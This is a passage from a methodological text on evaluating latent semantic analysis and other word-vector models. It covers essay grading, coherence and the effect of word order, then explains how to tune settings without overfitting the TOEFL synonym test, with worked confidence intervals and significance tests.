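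Negation appeared in 32 of the 50 queries, usually to exclude certain documents. When Dumais deleted the negated phrases by hand, performance improved by less than 2%. Word order also seems to matter little. Rau and Kamps (2022) scrambled the words in queries and passages for BERT, a neural language model that can use word order, and it ranked the passages about as well as before. A program can do well on most retrieval tests by getting the topic right, although the key does contain some finer distinctions, since LSA's most common false alarms were documents on the right subject that failed some restriction in the query.

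### Sitting an exam

A multiple-choice exam works like a synonym test, except that the question and the alternatives are represented by passage vectors. Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition* (1997), trained LSA on an introductory psychology textbook and gave it the four-alternative tests that two large classes had taken. LSA scored about 60% (about 47% after correction for guessing), which was below the class averages but enough to pass.

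LSA answered about half as many difficult questions correctly as easy ones. In their introduction, Landauer and colleagues add that it did significantly better on questions the test writers had classified as factual than on conceptual ones. One would expect this from a bag-of-words model, because the answer to a factual question often appears in the textbook near the words of the question, whereas a conceptual question may describe a situation the book never mentions. The breakdown by question type is therefore more informative than the total score. A passing score earned mostly on factual questions shows that the space links terms to their topics, but it is much weaker evidence that the space can support an inference.

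### Grading essays

Essay grades come closer to a judgement of what a whole passage says. Landauer and colleagues describe five ways to produce a grade from vectors. One compares the essay with others that teachers have already graded, finds the closest, and averages their grades in proportion to their cosines:

grade = Σⱼ cosⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ cosⱼ,

where gⱼ is the grade of essay j and cosⱼ is its cosine with the new essay. Another takes the cosine between the essay and a model text by an expert. Two more work sentence by sentence, matching the essay either with everything the students read or with the sentences that the instructor considers important. The last needs neither grades nor a model text. It arranges all the essays along the single line that best reproduces the distances between them, and treats position on the line as quality, though someone still has to decide which end is the good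 one.

The main experiment in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived* used 94 students' essays of about 250 words on the human heart. Two professional readers from the Educational Testing Service graded each essay from 1 to 5 for how much the student knew and correctly conveyed. The students also took a 40-point short-answer test on the same material. Landauer and colleagues built the space from 830 sentences of encyclopedia articles. They scored each essay by combining the cosine measure with the length of the essay's vector, which they interpret as the amount of relevant information.

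| Correlation of the LSA score with | Ten closest graded essays | Textbook section as model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | .68 | .64 |
| Reader 2 | .77 | .71 |
| Average of both readers | .77 | .72 |
| Short-answer test | .81 | .77 |

The two readers' grades had a correlation of .77 with each other, so LSA appears to agree with the readers as well as they agree with each other. But its .77 is a correlation with an average, which is the easier target, as it was with similarity ratings. If two readers correlate at r, a third who is just as good should correlate with their average at

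r √(2 / (1 + r)),

which is .82 here. LSA was therefore slightly worse than another reader would probably have been. The short-answer test is better evidence for LSA, because the readers' grades correlated with it at only .70. (The coarse five-point scale may have cost the readers a little.)

A second experiment used 273 psychology essays. The graders' scores correlated .65 with each other, and LSA's scores correlated .64 with the graders' average. For the 55 essays on attachment in children, the graders hardly agreed (.19), yet LSA's scores correlated .61 with their average. This is hard to call a success at measuring knowledge, because LSA took its grades from neighbouring essays and so could pick up one grader's habits. With only 55 essays, luck may also have helped.

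Agreement also depends on who does the grading. In *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, Foltz (1996) had four history graduates grade 24 essays about the Panama Canal. Their grades correlated with one another at .37 to .77. Each grader also chose the ten sentences they considered most important. LSA scores based on those sentences correlated with that grader's marks at .24 to .63, and the correlation was lowest for the least experienced grader. Foltz also scored the essays by their closeness to everything the students had read, and notes that this could be considered a measure of plagiarism, since a student who copied sentences from the texts would get a perfect score.

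### Measuring coherence

LSA can also estimate a text's coherence by averaging the cosines between the vectors of adjacent sentences. This measure depends on the order of the sentences but not on the order of words within them.

Landauer and colleagues report that it predicted readers' comprehension of texts about the heart with r = .93. According to Foltz, there were only four texts, all versions of one original. Researchers had made them for an earlier study by varying the links between sentences, for instance by replacing pronouns with nouns, and the links between larger sections, for instance by adding headings.

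| Links between sentences | Links between sections | Mean cosine, LSA | Mean cosine, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | .177 | .155 |
| weak | strong | .205 | .150 |
| strong | weak | .210 | .152 |
| strong | strong | .242 | .162 |

LSA ranked the most coherent version first and the least coherent last. Its averages explained 85% of the variance in the four comprehension scores, whereas word overlap, the same calculation without dimension reduction, explained less than 10%. Foltz calls the LSA result significant at p < .05. But with four points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation is 1 − |r|, here about .08, so the test must have been one-sided. The result is encouraging, but a correlation from four versions of one text can't show how well the measure would rank texts by different writers on different subjects.

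Coherence may also have little to do with essay grades. McNamara reports in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* that none of 26 measures of cohesion correlated with human ratings of essays. The better-rated essays had more sophisticated language and more of the features that make a text difficult.

### Does word choice carry most of the meaning?

Landauer and colleagues infer from the essay results that the meaning of a passage depends mainly on which words it contains and surprisingly little on syntax, though they advise caution until there is more research. They argue that if a method that ignores word order does as well as people, then word order was not necessary for the task. Examples like the two sentences about the bottle show that order sometimes matters, but not how often. They suspect that it is very hard to write a long, correct explanation whose words could be rearranged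 into a different one. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* supports this suspicion, at least for single sentences. It used a language model to search for the most plausible orders of a sentence's words, and found that the words can rarely form a sentence with substantially different information.

The argument shows only that word order was unnecessary for predicting these grades. Understanding the essays may still require it, because grades may follow something simpler than meaning. Length is the most obvious possibility. In the heart experiment, an essay's word count had a correlation of only .03 with its grade, so length can't explain LSA's success there. But the students had all been asked for about 250 words, so length had less chance to affect the grades.

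In other collections, length matters a great deal. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of .73 between length and human scores, and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports one of .71 in a different comparison. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a baseline that used only length scored .523, higher than any of the small language models tested.

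A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains when length is held constant:

r(m, h | l) = (r(m, h) − r(m, l) r(h, l)) / √((1 − r(m, l)²)(1 − r(h, l)²)),

where m is the model's score, h the human score and l the length. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the typical language model's scores correlated at .53 with human scores and .42 with length. The formula gives (.53 − .42 × .73) / √(.824 × .467), or .36, which matches the median that the study reports. About a third of the correlation is gone. Some of that loss may be undeserved, since a student who knows more has more to write, and it would be safest to report both figures.

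Shuffling the words is the most direct check on word order, but it is pointless for a bag-of-words space because the vector can't change. The test needs human graders or a model that can use order. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) studied three neural scorers and concluded that all three behave like bags of words. The scorers' agreement with human graders was between .74 and .78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one scorer, deleting the 40% of an essay's words that contributed least changed the score by less than 1%. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), shuffling the sentences changed the words' contributions to the score by less than .002% in two of the same scorers. Shuffling all the words changed the contributions by about .45% in one scorer and not noticeably in the other.

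These results are consistent with LSA's. A program that ignores order can still match graders well on ordinary essays, because students who know the subject tend to use its vocabulary. This doesn't show that graders ignore order too. Few teachers would give a shuffled essay its original grade, but these collections contain only ordinary essays, so they can't test this.

Incomplete shuffling can also mislead. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found that neural models trained on shuffled text did almost as well on later tasks as models trained on normal text. In reply, *Word Order Does Matter* (2022) showed that some information about order had survived the shuffling. Many neural models split words into smaller pieces, and shuffling whole words before the split keeps each word's pieces in order, so shuffling after the split removes more information about order.

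A nonsense essay can match the vocabulary of a model text without showing any understanding. Under the model-text method, a student could shuffle the words of the textbook section and hand in the result, whose vector would have a cosine of 1 with that of the model text. Repeating an essay's full text would leave its cosine unchanged, but would lengthen its vector if the program adds word vectors instead of averaging them.

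Some later scorers have been easier to fool than others. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite an earlier neural scorer whose scores rose by .93 on a six-point scale when an essay's text was duplicated. Their own system, which uses GPT-5 models, marked 545 short answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and duplicating the text lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the question's scenario made almost no difference (3.12), while adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28. The system also heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. An LSA scorer should penalise those too, as long as the two questions are on different topics.

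### Choosing a passage task

Before using a passage task, it is worth finding out what its key depends on, for instance by altering some of the passages and asking the people who made the key to judge them again. An essay about the heart might contain the sentence "The right ventricle pumps blood to the lungs, and the left ventricle pumps blood to the body."

| What changes | Alteration | Is the sentence still correct? | Effect on the vector |
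|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | swap "right" and "left" | no | none |
| Negation | add "never" before the first "pumps" | no | very small |
| Wording | replace "pumps" with "sends" | yes | small |
| Topic | substitute a sentence about graph theory | no longer relevant | large |

If the judges' ratings change only when the topic does, the answer key tests only topic, which is adequate for a space meant for searching documents. If the ratings also change with word order and negation, a bag-of-words space should score lower on the altered passages. Comparing its scores on the original and altered versions shows how much of its success came from vocabulary.

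Inference needs a separate check because a passage can support an answer it doesn't state. For example, a clot that travels from a leg vein will usually lodge in the lungs. A student can work this out from the sentence about the ventricles and the fact that veins return blood to the right side of the heart. Testers should note whether each item's answer appears in the training text or has to be worked out, and report the two groups separately, as Landauer and colleagues did with factual and conceptual questions.

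To test whether vectors capture the meaning of sentences, the wrong answers should contain the same words as the right one. If a question about the circulation includes the options "from the right ventricle to the lungs" and "from the lungs to the right ventricle", the topic alone doesn't show which is correct. A bag-of-words space gives both options the same cosine. If they tie for the highest cosine, the fair score for the item is one half.

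## Choosing dimensions and other settings without fitting the test

Each of these tests requires choosing a corpus, a weighting, a number of dimensions and other settings. Researchers can't tell from the corpus which choices are right, so they usually try several and keep those that score best on an external task, which is how Landauer and Dumais arrived at about 300 dimensions. Reporting that best score as the result is a problem, because a score depends partly on how good the space is and partly on how well it happens to suit the particular test items. Picking the highest of many scores therefore selects partly for a chance fit to those items.

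Suppose 100 spaces are equally good, each has an 85% chance of getting any TOEFL item right, and they make their mistakes independently. On average, the best of the 100 will score about 94%, but its expected score on a new set of items is 85%, like the others. Real spaces built from the same text share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. But 100 is a small number of spaces to try, and trying more increases the inflation.

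### How fast the settings multiply

In 2014, Lapesa and Evert, in *A Large Scale Evaluation of Distributional Semantic Models*, tested every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | British National Corpus, web pages, Wikipedia | 3 |
| Window size | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 words on each side | 5 |
| Window direction | left and right counted together or separately | 2 |
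| How to select context words | by frequency, or by how many words they occur with | 2 |
| Context words kept | 5,000 to 100,000 | 5 |
| Weighting | raw counts or one of six alternatives | 7 |
| Transformation of the weights | none, logarithm, square root, sigmoid | 4 |
| Distance measure | cosine or Manhattan | 2 |
| Measure of closeness | the distance itself, or a word's rank among the neighbours | 2 |
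| SVD | none, or 100 to 900 dimensions after dropping the first 0, 50 or 100 | 16 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 537,600 combinations, which took a computing cluster about five weeks to run. The 80-item TOEFL test has only 81 possible totals, so there was an average of more than 6,600 combinations per total. Scores ranged from 18.7%, which is below chance, to 98.7%, or one mistake. Lapesa and Evert call the top run "over-trained" and don't treat it as their result.

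Other settings are easy to overlook because they are built into a program. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), list several in word2vec. With a five-word window, the program gives the nearest context word full weight, the next one four fifths, and so on down to one fifth. It also randomly discards many occurrences of very common words. It draws random context words to contrast with the real ones, in proportion to their counts raised to the power 0.75, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is only 1,000 times as likely to be drawn.

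Levy, Goldberg and Dagan applied this last adjustment to PPMI, and scores rose by more than three points per task on average. Changing a single setting often helped more than switching to a better algorithm or a larger corpus. When they tuned all the methods over similar settings, none was consistently better, although earlier comparisons had favoured the neural ones. So a comparison between a paper's own tuned method and a rival run with default settings is weak evidence about which method is better.

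### The search of 2007

Bullinaria and Levy's 2007 study, the source of the category and distance comparison tests, was mainly a search through settings. They tried 14 combinations of vector type and distance measure on the British National Corpus, which has about 90 million words, and looked for the best window and number of context words for each. PPMI vectors compared by cosine scored highest on all three semantic tasks and also did well at sorting words into parts of speech. Their best TOEFL score was 85.0%, or 68 of 80 items. Their previous best was 75.0%, using plain probabilities and another distance measure.

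A window of one word on each side gave the best results on every task except TOEFL, where a window of four words whose weights fell with distance did slightly better. Testing on TOEFL alone would have led to recommending a different window, based on a small difference on 80 items.

The settings also interact. With PPMI and cosine, adding rarer context words generally helped, and scores on most tasks were still rising at 100,000 context words, though TOEFL scores slipped a little beyond about 10,000. With PPMI and Euclidean (straight-line) distance, TOEFL scores peaked at around 1,000 context words and then fell sharply. A researcher who chose Euclidean distance first and then tuned the number of context words would have concluded that rare context words do harm. Bullinaria and Levy had been similarly misled in their earlier work, where results from less effective vectors had suggested that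 small windows suit only grammatical tasks.

Leaving very common words out of the contexts, as search systems usually do with a stop list, significantly lowered scores. The 150 or so most frequent words, most of them grammatical, were enough on their own for a TOEFL score of about 65%.

Good settings for one corpus may not suit another. Bullinaria and Levy repeated the search on the 4.6 million words of encyclopedia text that Landauer and Dumais had used. PPMI with cosine was still best, but the best window grew to two words for TOEFL and the distance comparison, and to about eight for the category test. They explain that a wider window collects more counts, which matters more when text is scarce.

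On this corpus PPMI reached 72.5% on TOEFL, compared with LSA's 64.4%. (Samples of the British National Corpus of the same size averaged only 60.4%, so the quality of the text matters too.) The difference between PPMI and LSA is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the PPMI score is the best from a search over windows and context words, whereas Landauer and Dumais say they tuned only the number of dimensions.

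### A perfect score in 2012

In 2012 the same two researchers published a second study, using about two billion words of web text and adding SVD. They started from a table of PPMI values for words against context words and factorised it as LSA does. The usual word vectors are then the rows of TS, where T has a row for each word and S holds the singular values. They used instead the rows of

T Sᴾ,

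where P is an exponent applied to each singular value. John Caron had proposed this in 2001 for LSA. With P = 1 the vectors are the usual ones. Lower values of P reduce the influence of the first dimensions, which have the largest singular values. With P = 0 all dimensions have equal weight, and with a negative P the later dimensions have more weight than the first.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two words have the rows (.5, .5) and (.5, −.5) in T, so they agree on the first dimension and disagree on the second. The singular values are 16 and 1.

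| P | First word | Second word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, .5) | (8, −.5) | .99 |
| 0.25 | (1, .5) | (1, −.5) | .60 |
| 0 | (.5, .5) | (.5, −.5) | 0 |

With the usual weighting, the two words look almost identical because the first dimension far outweighs the second. At P = 0.25, their difference on the second dimension counts for much more.

With P = 0.25 and 5,000 dimensions, the 2012 vectors scored 100% on the 80 TOEFL items. Dropping the first 660 dimensions, which ordinary truncation would keep, and using 4,000 also gave 100%.

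The first dimensions can do harm because the dimensions that account for the most variance aren't necessarily useful for the semantic task. Bullinaria and Levy found that the first one mostly reflected people's names. Names often occur next to other names, which presumably creates a large block of high values in the table, so a dimension for names accounts for a lot of variance. But it doesn't help anyone choose between "imposed" and "requested" as a synonym of "levied".

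The first dimensions do contain useful information. Österlund, Ödling and Sahlgren (2015), in *Factorization of Latent Variables in Distributional Semantic Models*, repeated the experiment on the same web corpus, with a window of two words, and also got 100% on TOEFL. They found that the top 120 dimensions carried more information than the later ones about which words belong to the same category. Researchers still drop leading dimensions, however. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) reports gains from doing so when averaging word vectors into sentence vectors, especially for cross-language tasks.

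### Why 100% is not the method's score

Bullinaria and Levy did not regard 100% as their method's expected score, because they had found the settings by looking at TOEFL scores. One clear warning was that the settings for the version that dropped 660 dimensions were far from optimal on their other tasks.

Österlund and colleagues found the same disagreement between tasks. They also used SimLex-999 and BLESS, a test with 200 target words that checks which kinds of related word are closest to each target. The last column of the table shows a rule of thumb that I discuss below.

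| Test | Best number of dimensions to drop | Best exponent | Best score with dropping | Score with the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 379 | −1.4 | 100% | 100% |
| BLESS | 15 | 0.5 | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| SimLex-999 | 128 | −0.40 | .465 | .448 |

Österlund and colleagues replicated Bullinaria and Levy's perfect TOEFL score, but with different settings, including an exponent of −1.4 instead of 0.25. Many settings probably score at or near 100%, so the test can't distinguish between them.

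Analysts often keep just enough dimensions to cover 80% of the sum of the singular values. Österlund and colleagues instead suggest shrinking the leading dimensions until they make up only about 20% of the new sum, which in this case meant dropping 493 of them. This rule of thumb lowers scores only slightly on the three tests, and it needs no answer key. They derived it from the best settings for these same tests, though, so it still needs checking on others.

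Bullinaria and Levy tried several ways to avoid fitting their settings to the test. The simplest was to choose the settings using their three other semantic tasks before running TOEFL. This gave a TOEFL score of 100% with one version of the corpus and 97.5%, or two mistakes, with another.

They also used cross-validation, which divides the items of a single test into parts. The researcher chooses the settings using all the parts but one, scores the remaining part with those settings, and repeats this until every part has been scored. This way, no item is scored with settings that were chosen using it. The result was around 97.5%. Both remedies suggest that tuning had added very little to the score, perhaps two items.

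Finally, they divided the corpus into 12 subcorpora, built spaces from each, and compared settings with t tests. A t test compares the average difference between two settings' scores with how much the scores vary from one subcorpus to another. According to Österlund and colleagues, the study showed with strong statistical significance that the best exponent is below 1. This makes it unlikely that the advantage came from a peculiarity of one body of text. But the spaces were all scored on the same 80 questions, so the t tests can't rule out that a setting just suits those questions.

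These remedies don't undo earlier choices. Bullinaria and Levy had adopted PPMI, cosine and small windows partly because of TOEFL scores in 2007. A new test avoids this problem, and Levy and colleagues later supplied one with their 200 noun items. Vectors with the 2012 settings (P = 0.25 and 5,000 dimensions) scored 91.0% on it, against 87.0% for ready-made word2vec vectors. The fall from 100% to 91% shows that a perfect TOEFL score doesn't amount to perfect knowledge of synonyms. It doesn't measure overfitting, because the new test has different words and some faulty items, such as the one for "benefit".

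Default settings can also carry information about a test. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) sets the exponent to 0.5 because earlier work had found that this value did well on the same similarity and analogy tasks that the paper uses. The setting was therefore not independent of the test, even though nobody tuned anything in the new experiment.

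### Choosing a task to tune on

Tuning on a separate task works only if good settings for that task are also good for the final test. Lapesa and Evert tested this by choosing settings for each type of task and trying them on the others. On TOEFL, the settings chosen for TOEFL scored 92.5%, those chosen for similarity ratings 85.0%, and those chosen for clustering nouns only 75.0%. A compromise chosen to work across all three types scored 90.0%.

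This is partly because dropping the first dimensions helped on TOEFL but not in clustering. Bullinaria and Levy's settings transferred much better, but they had fewer options to choose from.

The distinction between similarity and association matters here as well. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia with windows of one and five words. Programmers still use such vectors where a model must be small and fast. These are the scores for ordinary untagged text at 100 dimensions, including SimVerb-3500, a set of similarity ratings for pairs of verbs:

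| Ratings | One-word window | Five-word window |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 nouns | .427 | .393 |
| SimVerb-3500 | .270 | .229 |
| MEN | .727 | .740 |
| WordSim-353 | .652 | .680 |

Anyone who tuned on MEN would choose the wider window and lose a few points on SimLex-999. The effect is clearer than the one Hill and colleagues found when they compared windows of two and ten words. A tuning task should therefore measure the same kind of closeness as the final test, but with different words.

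It also helps not to trust the single best run. Lapesa and Evert used regression to estimate how each setting, and each pair of settings, affected the score across all the runs with SVD. For TOEFL, the regression explained 89% of the variation in scores. They then picked the values that did well on average across the other settings, an average that one lucky run among 504,000 barely affects.

| Test | Best single run | Settings chosen by regression |
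|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, 80 items | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough, 65 pairs | .89 | .87 |
| WordSim-353, 353 pairs | .73 | .68 |
| Clustering, 402 nouns | .76 | .69 |
| Clustering, 44 nouns | .98 | .77 |

The largest gap is on the smallest clustering test, as one would expect if luck were responsible. Some of each gap may be a real loss, because settings that work well on average aren't necessarily the best combination. The regression also used scores from the same tests it was choosing settings for, so a setting that generally suited those 80 TOEFL items would still have an advantage. The 92.5% is a more cautious figure than 98.7%, but it isn't a score on unseen items.

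### Planting synonyms in the corpus

Many languages have no second vocabulary test to tune on, and some have no test at all. Fourtassi and Dupoux (2013), in *A corpus-based evaluation method for Distributional Semantic Models*, build a tuning task from the corpus itself. They choose a set of words and replace each occurrence at random with one of two made-up variants. "Art", for example, becomes "Art1" in about half of its occurrences and "Art2" in the rest. The two variants have the same meaning by construction, so a good space should put them close together.

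After building a space from the altered corpus, the program compares the cosines of the planted pairs with those of other pairs. The score is

A = probability that cos(planted pair) > cos(other pair),

which statisticians call the area under the curve. It is .5 for guessing and 1 if every planted pair is closer than every other pair.

Fourtassi and Dupoux then checked whether this score could substitute for human data. They built LSA spaces from one, two and four million words of Wikipedia, varying the number of dimensions from 2 to 1,000 and the passage length from 1 to 100 sentences. Their human data came from association norms. For each cue, they ranked a set of 1,093 words by cosine with the cue and noted how highly people's three most common responses ranked.

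Both measures improved with more text. Both were best at a few hundred dimensions and with passages of about ten sentences, or 170 words, close to the length Landauer and Dumais had used. The maximal information coefficient between the two measures was .677. This statistic ranges from 0 to 1, detects relationships of any shape, and is roughly comparable to the share of variance explained.

A second check used TOEFL and a corpus of six million words. Only 43 of the 80 items had all five words in the vocabulary. The best space, with 600 dimensions, answered 28 of those 43 correctly (65.1%). Fourtassi and Dupoux call this similar to LSA's original 64.4%, but that score covered all 80 items. Spaces that were better at finding planted pairs also tended to answer more items correctly, which is the result that matters for tuning. The strength of this relationship was .675.

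The method doesn't require splitting the whole vocabulary. About 500 randomly chosen words that occurred between 40 and 400 times in the four-million-word corpus predicted the association results as well as the original 1,093 words did (.717 in both cases). Sets of more common words gave no significant relationship.

These figures are promising, but they include some very poor spaces, such as those with two dimensions. A measure could produce such figures by detecting bad settings, even if it couldn't pick the best of several good ones. Splitting a word also halves how often it occurs, so the best settings might change. Fourtassi and Dupoux tested only LSA, so they call for more work before anyone relies on the measure for other models.

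Comparing "Art1" with "Art2" is much like Bullinaria and Levy's comparison of a word's vectors from two halves of a corpus, so it tests whether the vectors are reliable, not whether they capture meaning. Planted synonyms are therefore suitable for choosing settings, but the final score still has to come from an external task.

Another approach is to calculate the number of dimensions from the corpus. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) studies an artificial language with a very small vocabulary, for which the usual 100 to 300 dimensions seemed too many. The study used Yin and Shen's (2018) method to calculate 24 dimensions from the corpus, the vocabulary and the training algorithm. It then tested the vectors on word categories. Because these categories played no part in the calculation, the number of dimensions wasn't fitted to the test, though the calculation can't establish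 that 24 is the best number for capturing meaning.

### A protocol for choosing settings

1. Decide whether the space should capture similarity, association or something else. Choose a final test that measures this, and don't score any space on it yet.
2. Check that the corpus contains the words in the final test, and decide how to score items with missing words. This requires the words but not the answers.
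3. Write down every setting and the values to try, including those built into the software. Note where the default values came from, and whether anyone chose them using the final test.
4. Choose a tuning task that asks for the same kind of closeness with different words. If there isn't one, plant synonyms, using about 500 words of middling frequency. With a large enough final test, such as the 200 noun items, set half of the items aside for tuning. With a small one, use cross-validation.
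5. Search combinations of settings instead of tuning them one at a time. Prefer values that do well alongside many others to the single highest score.
6. Give any rival method a search of the same size on the same tuning task and, where possible, the same corpus.
7. Fix the settings and run the final test once. With cross-validation, report the combined score on the items left out. If the best score from a search also appears in the paper, label it as such and give the number of combinations tried.
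8. Rebuild the space from separate parts of the corpus with the same settings, and report how much the score varies. The next step is to work out how much it could vary with a different set of items, which calls for a confidence interval.
9. If the final score leads to a change in the settings, treat that test as a tuning task from then on and find a new one for the final score.

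## Checking a score against chance, simple baselines and other tasks

Even a score unaffected by tuning depends on which items are in the test, and with 80 items, a few lucky ones can raise it by several points. A researcher therefore needs to know how much the score might change with different items. It also helps to know how a much simpler method would score and whether the same vectors do well on other tasks.

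### What 80 items can establish

Suppose that the 80 TOEFL items are a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, and that a space would answer a proportion p of the whole pool correctly. If it answers x of the sampled items correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for p has two limits, which satisfy

P(x or more right | p = lower limit) = .025 and P(x or fewer right | p = upper limit) = .025.

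For LSA's 51.5 right answers, ACL gives an interval of 52.9% to 74.8%. (The method expects a whole number of right answers, so this lies between the intervals for 51 and 52.) A common approximation is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed proportion and n the number of items. It gives .644 ± .105, or about 54% to 75%. The approximation is poor near 100%, and for a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width.

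The exact method still works for Bullinaria and Levy's 80 out of 80. No upper limit is needed, and the lower limit is 95.5%, the solution to p⁸⁰ = .025. A space with a perfect score might therefore still miss about one question in 22. ACL lists a lower limit of 96.3%, the solution to p⁸⁰ = .05. That limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% in one tail, whereas the other intervals in the same column put 2.5% in each tail. Either choice is defensible, but a paper should state which one it used.

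Ruling out guessing takes far fewer right answers. A blind guesser averages 20 out of 80 and gets 27 or more about 5% of the time. The chance of guessing 51 or more correctly is less than one in a trillion, so guessing is not a plausible explanation for LSA's score. It could explain the scores of the spaces with two or three dimensions. They got about 28 items right, which a blind guesser would match or beat 3% of the time, and Landauer and Dumais tried many spaces, which made a score that high more likely to occur by chance.

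LSA's score and the college applicants' average differ by a tenth of an item, but the interval shows that LSA's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be ten points higher or lower. The applicants' average would change with new items too, probably in the same direction, since items that are hard for people are often hard for LSA. The gap may therefore vary less than either score, but measuring how much it varies requires LSA's and the applicants' answers to each item.

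None of these intervals allows for a different corpus or for settings chosen on the test. They cover only the luck of the items.

### Two models on the same items

Comparing two models by checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose that one gets 68 items right and the other 59. Their intervals, 75% to 92% and 63% to 83%, overlap a good deal. But most items may be easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't help to decide which is better. Only the items on which they disagree do. Here is an invented breakdown:

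| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 54 | 14 |
| First model wrong | 5 | 7 |

The models disagree on 19 items, and the first model wins 14 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test (also known as the exact version of McNemar's test) calculates how often 19 tosses would split 14 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction:

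p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(19, k) / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 16,664 / 524,288 = .064.

Here C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 19 items. A lead of nine items, or eleven percentage points, is therefore not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

The same totals can lead to quite different conclusions:

| Items only the first model gets right | Items only the second gets right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | .004 |
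| 14 | 5 | .064 |
| 21 | 12 | .16 |

A test that treated the scores as coming from separate sets of items would give .08 in all three cases. Readers can't reconstruct the right p-value from two published totals, so papers should release the answers item by item, or at least the two counts of disagreements. (If some items earn partial credit, a permutation test can replace the sign test. It repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen items and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.)

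Similarity ratings need a paired test too, and Faruqui and colleagues complain that papers consistently leave it out. They recommend Steiger's test, which compares two models' correlations with the same human ratings. One version, which the statistician E. J. Williams devised and Steiger endorsed in 1980, is

t = (r₁ − r₂) √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³) ],

where D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂.

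Here r₁ and r₂ are the models' correlations with the ratings, r̄ is their average, r₁₂ is the correlation between the two models' cosines, and n is the number of word pairs. Suppose that two models score .70 and .66 on the 353 pairs of WordSim-353. If their cosines correlate at .90, t is 2.35 and p is about .02. If they correlate at only .60, t is 1.26 and p is about .21. (The formula was meant for ordinary correlations, so with ranks the result is approximate.)

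Most papers don't report the correlation between the models. Faruqui and colleagues describe how Rastogi and colleagues got around this by calculating the smallest difference that could be significant on each common dataset, given an upper limit on how closely the two models agree. Rastogi's group found that, by this standard, the improvements earlier papers had reported on small datasets were not significant.

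### Thousands of items from WordNet

If the invented comparison had used twice as many items and the disagreements had split in the same proportion, 28 to 10, its p-value would have been .005. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005), in *New Experiments in Distributional Representations of Synonymy*, automatically generated a much larger set of 23,570 items. They made two items from every pair of words that share a synonym set in WordNet, using each word once as the stem. The three wrong alternatives are random words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms of either word in the pair. One item has the stem "technology" and the alternatives "engineering", "difference", "department" and "west".

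They left out inflected forms and pairs with similar spellings, such as "group" and "grouping", which would be too easy. They also required every word to occur at least 1,000 times in their billion-word news corpus, so missing or rare words can't explain a low score. They put the margin of error for most scores at 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a score of 82% on a 300-item version of the TOEFL test.

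The margin of 0.6 is probably somewhat too small, because the items aren't independent. It would be 0.8 if the two items from each pair always had the same outcome, and the items are also related because many words appear in several pairs. Even so, the test can detect differences that a test with 80 items would miss.

Generating items can also make the right answer easier to guess from word frequency. Words with many senses have many synonyms in WordNet, so they often appear as stems and right answers, and they also tend to be common. The wrong alternatives are an ordinary mix. Choosing the most frequent alternative therefore scores 35.2% without using the stem, ten points above blind guessing. A vector space could benefit from this too if it places words of similar frequency close together, as many do. Scores on this test should therefore be compared with a baseline of 35%, and anyone who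 generates items should calculate the equivalent figure or match the alternatives for frequency.

Freitag and colleagues answered 100 questions for each part of speech themselves and averaged 88.4%. On the full test, the best earlier measure of closeness, by Ehlert, scored 67.6%, and a variant that gives more weight to rare contexts scored 72.2%. On 298 items from the 300-item TOEFL test, the two measures scored 83.6% and 84.2%, a difference of about two questions.

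The small test may have been too noisy to show the difference that appeared on the big one, but the tests also differ in content. The stem and answer of a TOEFL item have 4.6 senses between them on average, compared with 7.5 for the generated noun items and 10.4 for the verbs. The two measures did equally well on items with few senses, and the new one was ahead only on items with many. Adding more TOEFL items might therefore not have revealed a 4.6-point gap. Freitag and colleagues had also tuned the new measure on the generated items, and they say they don't know whether its settings suit only that test.

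### What a method without vectors can score

A good score is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. LSA does much better than a method that uses no vectors and counts the passages each alternative shares with the stem. On the encyclopedia used for LSA, that method scored 11% after correction for guessing, or about 27 right answers out of 80, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

Turney got a very different result from the same kind of counting by using the web. The AltaVista search engine indexed about 350 million pages at the time, and Turney scored each alternative by

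score = pages with the stem near the alternative / pages with the alternative,

where "near" means within ten words. Dividing by the second count stops common words from winning just by being common. For the stem "levied", "requested" occurred near it on 216 pages and "believed" on only 80, but "requested" is so much more common that its score is lower. "Imposed", the right answer, scored more than fifty times as high as either.

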